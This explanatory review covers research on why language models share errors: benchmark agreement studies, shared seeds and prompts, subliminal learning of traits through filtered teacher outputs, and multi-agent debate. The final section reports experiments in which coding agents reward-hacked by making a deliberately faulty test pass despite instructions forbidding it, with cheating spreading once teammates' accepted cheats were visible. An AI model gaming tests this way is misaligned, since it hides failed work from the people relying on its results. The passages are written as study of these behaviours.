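The judges on Kohli's panel came from seven developers and still tended to misjudge the same sentence pairs. Two models can share their weights, a base model, much of their training text or a style of post-training. One may have learned from text that the other wrote, or an experimenter may have given both the same prompt or random seed. Researchers usually see only which answers were right or wrong and have to infer the cause. This is difficult because some questions are hard for everyone and some have a wrong answer key. Software engineers learned in the 1980s that even programs written by different people fail together.

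### Programs written separately also fail together

In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 independently written versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Each version ran on a million test inputs, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

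For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that each program fails on 10% of tricky inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But they fail together on 1% of tricky inputs, which is one input in ten thousand overall, or a hundred times as often. This happens because both programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

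The programmers shared a specification, and presumably much of their education, so their work was not fully independent. Still, the experiment provides a baseline for language models. If two models err together more often than chance would predict, that alone doesn't show that common training is the reason.

The question has also become practical again for software, because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of one program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). If one model writes them all, the versions have far more in common than Knight and Leveson's did.

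### Agreement in error across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option, which excludes agreement on right answers.

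On Hugging Face, pairs of models agreed on 42% of these questions on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

A regression then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. The table shows the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and how many percentage points each feature adds.

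| | Hugging Face | Helm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two average models, nothing recorded in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not recorded |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |
| Both two standard deviations more accurate than average | +14.6 | +32.2 |

Models of similar size also agree more. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture adds about as much agreement as being two standard deviations more accurate than average. On Helm, accuracy affects agreement far more than sharing a company does. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging even when they look different.

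The same researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two average models from different companies, the deviations from a human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because an unusual human rating makes both models deviate in the same direction. Sharing a company had no statistically significant effect in this task.

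A company's name is also an imperfect guide to what two models share. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. If some models from different companies have an undisclosed connection, the regression understates how much common origins matter.

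### Wrong keys, tempting options and hard questions

As with the judges in the previous section, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the measured errors when models are more accurate. Two models that both answer such a question correctly are marked as making the same mistake, so more accurate models could agree more often on the questions they both "miss" without becoming more alike. Suppose that 3% of the answer keys on a four-option test are wrong, and that two models make their real mistakes independently and at random. If each model knows 60% of the answers, they agree on 36% of the questions they both "miss", which is barely above chance. If each knows 90%, they agree on 73%.

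Some answer keys are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a science question where the listed answer was B but all four models tested answered D. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, the source of the Hugging Face questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options, and on six more, 36 of them agreed on a wrong option. Such questions have either a wrong key or a very tempting wrong option, and one has to read them to tell which.

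When nearly every model misses a question, the cause is often the question itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten that the fewest models got right. Two of these asked about a resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". One had a misprinted option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Most of the others were ambiguous, contested or specific to one case.

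But only five of the 305 questions were missed by every model. Most mistakes were on questions that some models got right, and the models that missed those questions usually chose the same wrong option. Manrique and colleagues reported 87% agreement on the wrong option, averaged over all questions with errors. (If they included questions that only one model missed, each would count as full agreement and raise the average.) Some wrong options must be more tempting than others, so random picking is too low a baseline. A better baseline would be how often humans who miss a question choose the same wrong option, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Manrique and colleagues measured.

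Manrique and colleagues also found that models gave similar answers when they had similar ability, rather than when they came from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison includes right answers, though, and two models that each get 90% of the questions right must agree on at least 80% of them.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues to test how much of the correlation comes from question difficulty. They fitted an item response theory model, a tool from educational testing that gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. It uses these to predict how likely each answer is to be right. Any remaining correlation is agreement that ability and difficulty can't explain. Allowing for difficulty removed much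 of the correlation, and for some pairs of models the remainder was slightly negative.

This doesn't mean the models are independent. Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the same models' answers, so if all the models share a misconception, the item looks hard. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone and finding hardly any excess correlation. It appeared only as they added other companies' models, whose different answers helped distinguish items that were hard for everyone from those that were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Their analysis also gives each answer option its own difficulty. If most models choose the same wrong option, the analysis can count that option as hard to reject, even though choosing it may be the kind of shared mistake the analysis is meant to find.

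They also proved that some set of hidden item properties can explain *any* pattern of right and wrong answers as independent. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether models share misconceptions or merely face hard questions. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the order of the options or how the models learn, and see whether the correlation changes too.

Shared errors reduce the effective number of votes in a majority vote whatever their cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Adding a different model can correct a misconception that the first models share, but it won't help with a question that is missing a necessary document or has a wrong answer key.

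Leaked answers are another rival explanation. If two models have seen the answers to the same 30% of a test, and each independently gets half of the remaining questions right, their errors will have a correlation of 0.23 even though they share no misconception. But leaks can't easily explain Kim and colleagues' agreement figures, because a model that has memorised the listed answer to a question won't be marked wrong on it.

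### Shared seeds, shared prompts and favourite letters

Identical weights are the simplest cause of shared mistakes. Two copies with the same prompt and random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random draws) will normally write the same text, so the second copy's vote adds no information. With different seeds, their answers can differ, but they still tend to get the same questions wrong.

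Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined seeds and prompts by having small models answer a whole test up to a hundred times. Because a model's knowledge is the same on every pass, a gap in that knowledge can't cause it to get two questions right on one pass and both wrong on another. If the results on two questions do vary together across passes, something in the set-up must link them.

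Ali detected no clusters of questions in 12 runs where every answer had its own seed. Clusters did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a seed. The sampler then uses the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favours the letter B favours it in every question answered at that step. Clusters also appeared when all the questions in a pass had the same worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but two of its passes agreed more often on borderline questions if their prompts had an example in common. Copies that share a prompt can therefore share mistakes that a different prompt would have prevented.

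Ali then compared 24 models from ten families on 500 questions, rearranging the options so that each right answer appeared once under every letter. If models fail a question because they lack the same knowledge, they should fail it wherever the right answer is placed, whereas errors caused by a favourite letter should vary with the right answer's letter. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors varied with the letter. This pattern was due mainly to one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies.

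A strong preference for one answer letter can make models agree often. If two models guess on a four-option test, and each puts 70% of its guesses on A and 10% on each other letter, they choose the same option on 62% of the questions that both miss. This is slightly more than the average on Helm. Few large models are likely to have such a strong preference, but it is easy to check by rotating the options.

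When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every position, the remaining pattern was barely significant and depended mostly on two pairs of near-duplicate models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because Ali's test already adjusts for skill and difficulty, and it measures which questions models get wrong rather than which wrong options they choose. The test could also miss a weaker pattern, since in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

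### A common base model

Several comparisons suggest that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. On Helm, one of Meta's image-reading models gave the same wrong answer as the text-only model it was built on for 97% of the questions that both missed. In Ali's data, the two pairs of near-duplicates had the highest leftover correlations of all 276 pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment of true and false claims from its internal activity. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

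These results are consistent with the idea that sharing a base model leads to shared mistakes, but none of them isolates that effect. Models in the same family or from the same company often also share training text and post-training, and models of different sizes can't share weights even if they have the same name. Kim and colleagues use "same architecture" to mean the same network design, which two models can have without sharing any weights. A cleaner experiment would post-train several base models in the same way and one base model in several ways, then compare which questions the resulting assistants miss.

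Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned one base model for different tasks and correlated the average performance of the resulting models. A high correlation would mean that a good base model tends to produce good fine-tuned models, but it wouldn't show that those models get the same items wrong.

A shared base model seems to strengthen the correlation between models' mistakes rather than create it. Most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families, as in Gorbett and colleagues' data, or from different developers, as in Kohli's panel.

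### Overlapping text and similar post-training

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so models from different companies can easily pick up the same misconceptions. Li, Sarna and Lin showed that models trained on the same data can make correlated errors, but that the type of model also matters. Two convolutional networks (a design for processing images) made very similar errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model trained on the same pictures. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so they share a general design as well as much of their training text.

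Researchers can sometimes identify a specific habit that models share. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used models' guesses about the size of statistical effects. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96 across 34 effects, partly because the models' guesses tended towards the overall relationship between a variable and an outcome, when the task called for the relationship that remains after accounting for other variables. Correcting for this confusion lowered the correlations on real datasets whose variables overlapped, but correlations remained in an artificial test with randomised data. The models may well have learned the mistake from people, since many textbooks warn against it, but the result doesn't show where it came from.

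There is even less evidence about post-training. Human raters may reward the same confident, helpful style in every company's models and so make their judgments more alike. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues that found less variety in a model's outputs after training on human ratings. But that finding concerns variety within one model, and a model can become more consistent without becoming more like its competitors. Some pairs of models responded alike to the random strings in the previous section, which shows that models share habits unrelated to knowledge, but not whether those habits come from the training text, the post-training or the design of the network.

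### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one. If that text contains mistakes, the new model can learn them directly. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tell a teacher model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. They train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the prompt about cats, and then ask it for its favourite animal. Some students name the cat far more often than they did before training.

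Cloud and colleagues observed this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. They explain it by the weights that both started from. Suppose that a teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d, which makes it love cats. Let J be the table of how strongly each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the untrained student's by about J × d. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer moves its weights in the direction Jᵀ × J × d. To see whether this points the same way as d, multiply the two together:

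**dᵀ × (Jᵀ × J × d) = |J × d|²**

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, both 0. The model's number output is the sum of the weights, and its liking for cats is the first weight alone. The teacher's first weight then rises to 1, which raises both its number output and its liking for cats to 1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's number output. This training raises both of the student's weights equally to 0.5, so its liking for cats also rises to 0.5. In a model with different starting weights, the liking for cats might instead depend on the difference between the two weights, and the same training would leave it at 0.

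The argument covers only one small step, and it guarantees the direction of the effect but not that the effect will be large enough to notice. Strictly, it also applies only to a teacher with altered weights, not to one with a special prompt.

Later experiments mostly support Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits do not transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on such answers, scored up to 59.8% on letter counting, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

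Models built from the same base model share their initial weights, their training text and the order of that text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined these factors separately, using families of small models whose developers had varied one or more of them. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much more probability these students gave the animal than their matched controls did.

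| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
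| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was by far strongest within a single model, but it was statistically detectable in every row, so it doesn't require common initial weights. Sharing them helped considerably among the Pythia models, and sharing the training text helped at least as much among the OLMo models.

When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next fragment, Tang and colleagues found that being the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so students can pick up the preference more directly. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely fragments, removing the animal names eliminated almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

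The effect also depends heavily on the details of training. Nief and colleagues trained a student to like wolves under a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that called it ChatGPT. It then named the wolf in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% when the prompt called it Qwen. They attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a method that limits how training can change the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They did find that LoRA strengthened transfer. On the same 25,800 number sequences, a student named the cat 3% of the time after unrestricted training and 87% after the most restricted form of LoRA. But other ways of limiting the change to the weights, and more training data, strengthened it too. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

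These experiments show that training on a model's outputs can pass on preferences, and at least one skill, even after filtering, and that this happens most readily when the teacher and student share a base model. Such transfer is therefore a plausible cause of shared errors among one developer's models, although none of the experiments measured whether a student misses the same questions as its teacher. It is a much weaker explanation for errors shared by models from different companies, unless one company trains on text that explicitly contains mistakes made by another's model.

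### Do separate forecasts and stock calls lean the same way?

A shared misreading does the most damage when members read different evidence but all err in the same direction, as in the first section's example of a hundred copies. Multiple-choice tests are of little use for studying this because every model sees the same question. Errors in forecasts and stock recommendations have a direction, so researchers can use them to check whether models tend to lean the same way across cases.

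*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o's errors and Claude's, 0.75 between GPT-4o's and Gemini's, and 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's. The average correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78 when the 27% of questions on which all three models were suspiciously confident and right were excluded, so prior knowledge of the outcomes doesn't explain the shared errors.

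Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise added. But the correlation between errors is high even for forecasters who have nothing in common, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two people who know nothing each pick probabilities at random, centred on 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 40% of the questions resolve yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Both are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove this effect.

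On average, all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, as did InfoDelphi's forecasts. The cause could be a shared bias towards expecting events to happen, or it could be caution, since a forecaster who stays close to 50% will overestimate yes on average when most questions resolve no. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar network designs as causes, but doesn't test any of them.

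In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) analysed daily Buy and Sell calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made separately on 24 large American stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

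As with the forecasts, the correlation mostly reflects how often the models gave the same answer. If three models all answer Buy for the same stock, they are all right or all wrong, depending on whether it rises. Two models that independently answered Buy at random 97% of the time would have an error correlation of about 0.88 if 60% of the stocks rose.

Claude's calls across different stocks and days are better evidence that a model can lean the same way on nearly every case it sees. Of 1,109 calls, 1,089 were Buys, and the share of Buys stayed high every month, even during the sell-off of October and November. If an operator gave each copy one of these stocks and asked whether the whole market would rise, the copies would probably agree that it would without having found much evidence for it.

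Recommending Buy for nearly every stock doesn't necessarily mean the models misread the evidence, though. The stocks in the sample rose over the following 20 trading days in 53% of cases in calm markets and 62% after a fall, so a model with no information about a company would be right more often with Buy than with Sell. Zhang's analysis also leaves out days on which a model recommended holding a stock, and an uncertain model may have chosen Hold rather than Sell. DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls, but for the great majority of them at least one of the other two models made no call, so the 97% figure excludes many of the cases in which the models differed. Testing the models on pairs of fictional companies with equally strong evidence in opposite directions would show whether they give more weight to good news than to bad.

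## Does discussion among copies correct shared errors or strengthen them?

Discussion might still help copies correct mistakes caused by a bias they share. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that debate can't give copies new information when they all hold the same evidence, but debate might help them use what they have. A model may make a slip in one run and avoid it in the next, so a copy that reads both attempts could notice it.

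### How a debate works

Researchers call the usual procedure *multi-agent debate*. Each copy first answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning. Each copy then receives the others' responses and gives an updated answer. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority answer from the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, tested discussion among copies of ChatGPT. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 595 gems and another counted 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken copy fixed its number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560, then accepted 595 one round later.

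Debate among three copies over two rounds scored 82% on arithmetic problems, compared with 69% for a majority vote and 67% for a single copy. On school mathematics the scores were 85%, 81% and 77%, and debate's lead over the vote was within the margins of error. Du and colleagues also describe cases in which every copy was wrong at first but the group reached the right answer. They found that the copies were fairly quick to agree with one another, and that prompts that made them slower to agree led to longer debates and better answers.

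### Voting accounts for most of the gain

Later work was less favourable to debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared two groups of five copies on seven benchmarks, where one group debated and the other only voted. The table shows average accuracy when each copy could read all the others' answers.

| | Single copy | Vote of five | Two-round debate | Five-round debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
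| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead over the two-round debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where a single copy scored 81%, the vote 99% and the debate 76%. Without that task, the two methods tie at 73% for Qwen, but the vote still leads by 2.5 points for Llama. The vote also takes much less computation, since each copy answers only once.

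Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a copy's belief is a set of counts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a copy starts with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 60%. In each round it reads five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. On average three of the five are right, which brings the counts to six and four and leaves its belief in the right answer at 60%. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. These changes cancel on average, which makes the belief a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its current one.

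In this example, one round of debate lowers the accuracy of a majority vote among five copies from 68.3% to 66.7%. Each copy is as accurate as before, but all five have now read the same answers, so they are wrong together more often and their combined votes provide less information.

The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. Copies with the same prompt and evidence meet this condition at the start, and they continue to meet it if every copy reads all the others. The theorem's more questionable assumption is that a copy counts answers without judging them, so a wrong answer changes its belief as much as a right one.

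Choi and colleagues gave right answers more influence by using the answer key to freeze any copy that had answered correctly, so that discussion could not change its answer. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, but anything that favours the truth would have a similar effect, such as new evidence or a member that can recognise a correct argument. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer drifts upwards if an agent's own critique of the answers tends to favour the right one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, get upward drift by giving more weight to confident answers, provided that confidence correlates with being right.

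Another theorem shows that debate can beat a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the two theorems together. They don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what an agent learns from reading an answer.

### Which errors can a debate correct?

A small calculation shows what the drift depends on. Two copies independently answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability p. Each then reads the other's answer. A copy is right and has a wrong partner with probability p × (1 − p), and in that case it abandons its right answer with probability h. It is wrong and has a right partner with the same probability, and then it switches with probability b. Its expected accuracy therefore changes by

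**p × (1 − p) × (b − h)**

When b equals h, the change is zero, as in Choi and colleagues' model. When b is larger than h, debate helps, but it helps little if nearly every copy makes the same mistake. Hardly any copies then have the right answer, so the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero.

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured rates similar to b and h by having a user suggest an answer to the model.

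| Model | Accepts a correct suggestion (b) | Gives in to a wrong one (h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% |

With GPT-4o's rates, one exchange would raise accuracy from 50% to 68% on a question that splits the copies evenly, but only from 5% to 8% on a question that 5% of copies get right. Even the larger gain is probably an overestimate, because Nee and colleagues' rates are averages over many questions, including easy ones on which the model is confident, while copies disagree mostly on questions where they are uncertain. With Gemma's rates, discussion would make the copies less accurate.

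*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a debate's net gain over a vote into three parts: right answers adopted from a minority, right answers that no copy had at the start, and right majority answers that the debate overturns. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a vote gets 70 right, only a minority has the right answer on 15, and no copy has it on the other 15. If the debate adopts six of the right minority answers and produces one new right answer, but overturns seven of the 70, it gets no more right than the vote. Copies can therefore be quite good at recognising when a minority is right and still do worse by debating than by voting, because right majorities are much more common than right minorities.

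Zhao and colleagues found that debate gave no gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B, but a persistent gain for the newer Qwen3-4B. With the same computing budget for both methods, the newer model averaged 74.8% in ordinary debate and 71.6% in a vote. Most of the difference comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets of questions, debate led by an average of only 0.8 points. Some models therefore seem to use more than the count of answers when they debate, but the benefit is small on most subjects.

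### A theory of shared misconceptions

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) examines what happens when the whole group shares an error. In its theory, an agent reads a question, infers which underlying concept it involves, and answers according to that concept. The agent also uses the other agents' responses as evidence about which concept is right. For each concept, it multiplies its initial weight by the probability of each response it has read, assuming that concept is the right one.

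Because these probabilities multiply, repeated responses can shift the odds a lot. If each of ten responses is 1.5 times as probable under a misconception as under the correct concept, together they multiply the odds of the misconception by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. When the ten responses come from copies that read the same question, multiplying them overcounts the shared evidence, just as the uncorrected sum does.

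Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of discussion changes the concept to which they assign the highest probability approaches zero. If many responses point to one concept, it eventually influences the agents' answers more than the question does. They prove that the group's expected accuracy after the last round falls as more members share a misconception. They expect that adding other models would seldom solve this, because different models' training data overlap so much.

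The first of these results also applies to correct beliefs, so a large group of copies that starts with the right concept will tend to keep it. The theory treats a response only as evidence about the concept and does not separately model an agent that checks an argument line by line. It therefore fits questions of fact or interpretation better than proofs or calculations, where one good argument can outweigh many wrong answers.

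### Giving up right answers

Some real debates do worse than the neutral model predicts. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates among three agents on common-sense questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU and school mathematics. The table compares the majority vote before and after the debate in groups of copies.

| Three copies of | Common sense | MMLU | Mathematics |
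| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

The changes for GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance. The weaker models mostly lost accuracy, by up to nine points. Mixing models had no consistent effect. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, but rose from 58% to 63% for a group with one agent of each kind.

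Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. This just means the average agent became less accurate, so it doesn't explain the losses. A more useful clue is that agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. The researchers then promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, to reduce the influence of agreement on their answers. This didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases it increased them.

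The agents in these debates read each other's reasoning, so bad arguments may have persuaded them. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) tested models without any arguments. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw only how many peers had chosen another option, and answered again. The models still changed their answers often. They abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers disagreed with one another. Copies that share a misconception also give each other a unanimous wrong answer.

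Hu points out that it is hard for an agent to block its harmful revisions and keep the beneficial ones. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that recognises harmful revisions must also recognise right answers. Hu tested several signals, including the model's stated confidence and its internal activity, in six families of models. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64–89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions (guessing would give 50%). One filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful revisions, but also most of the beneficial ones. Hu also changed the models' internal activity to increase or decrease their trust in themselves. This affected how often they revised, but not which answers they revised.

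These figures apply to agents that learn only how their peers voted. A good argument could help an agent see that its first answer was wrong, but the agents in Hu's experiment saw no arguments. Hu also counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is wrong too.

Hu then let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise their answers in response to each other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus in 71–100% of cases when most agents started out right, and in 0–32% when most started out wrong. Adding agents made no difference, and groups of different models scored below their best member. When a minority had the right answer, the rest outvoted it in at least 71% of cases. Some of these figures come from as few as five questions.

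A vote on the first answers would presumably have gone wrong on many of the same questions, so debate didn't create all of these errors. But it removed the disagreement among the copies, which was a useful sign that an answer needed checking. To keep that sign, an operator has to save the answers the copies gave before the debate.

### Biases that appear only in groups

In the studies described so far, the group either kept its members' bias or strengthened it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) that interaction can also create a bias or reverse one. They used a naming game in which two randomly chosen copies at a time each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers its last five encounters and nothing else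 about the group.

To study large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then simulated the game from those probabilities. They checked the simulations against games the models actually played. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words with social meaning.

In some games, groups of 24 copies strengthened a preference that a single copy already had. In others, copies with no initial preference nearly always settled on the same word. A single copy of GPT-4o was neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98% and groups of a thousand always. A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

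A reversal is possible because a copy's choices depend on more than its initial preference. Flint and colleagues measured that preference when the copy's memory was empty. Once the game starts, the copy also reacts to what its partners said. It might slightly prefer one word at first but switch to the other more readily than it switches back. The copies also share this tendency, so it pushes the whole group in one direction. Testing the model alone would reveal only the initial preference.

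Small groups can settle on either word because a few early matches decide the outcome. In large groups these chance effects average out, much as a large vote settles on the model's most common answer. The group size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from 2 copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a handful of copies could therefore fail to show what thousands would do.

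The game has no right answer, and the copies earned points for matching each other, so it is evidence about how groups form conventions rather than how they abandon correct answers. But agents often have to settle on conventions, such as names and formats, and if a bias determines which one they choose, it may go unnoticed.

### Cheating after a teammate has cheated

Discussion can also change how copies behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing programs to satisfy particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for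 example by writing a program that returned the wrong result the test expected.

Most of the 17 experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. When copies worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put copies in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from telling the teams, in one sentence of their instructions, that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file but not the sentence.

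Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In live teams, this comparison can't separate imitation from a shared disposition to cheat. A problem that leads one copy to cheat will probably lead others to cheat too, so the agents who see a cheat tend to be those who would have cheated anyway. The 4% rate is some evidence of this, since it is far below the 33% rate among agents who had not yet seen anyone's work.

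Vaid's other experiments do separate the two, because Vaid planted the file and chose what each agent saw. The table shows how many agents cheated on the same problems as the number of accepted cheats in the file increased.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents in the same row have the same weights and the same problems, so the difference comes from what they saw. A shared disposition explains some of Luna's cheating, but not the rise from 44% to 96%.

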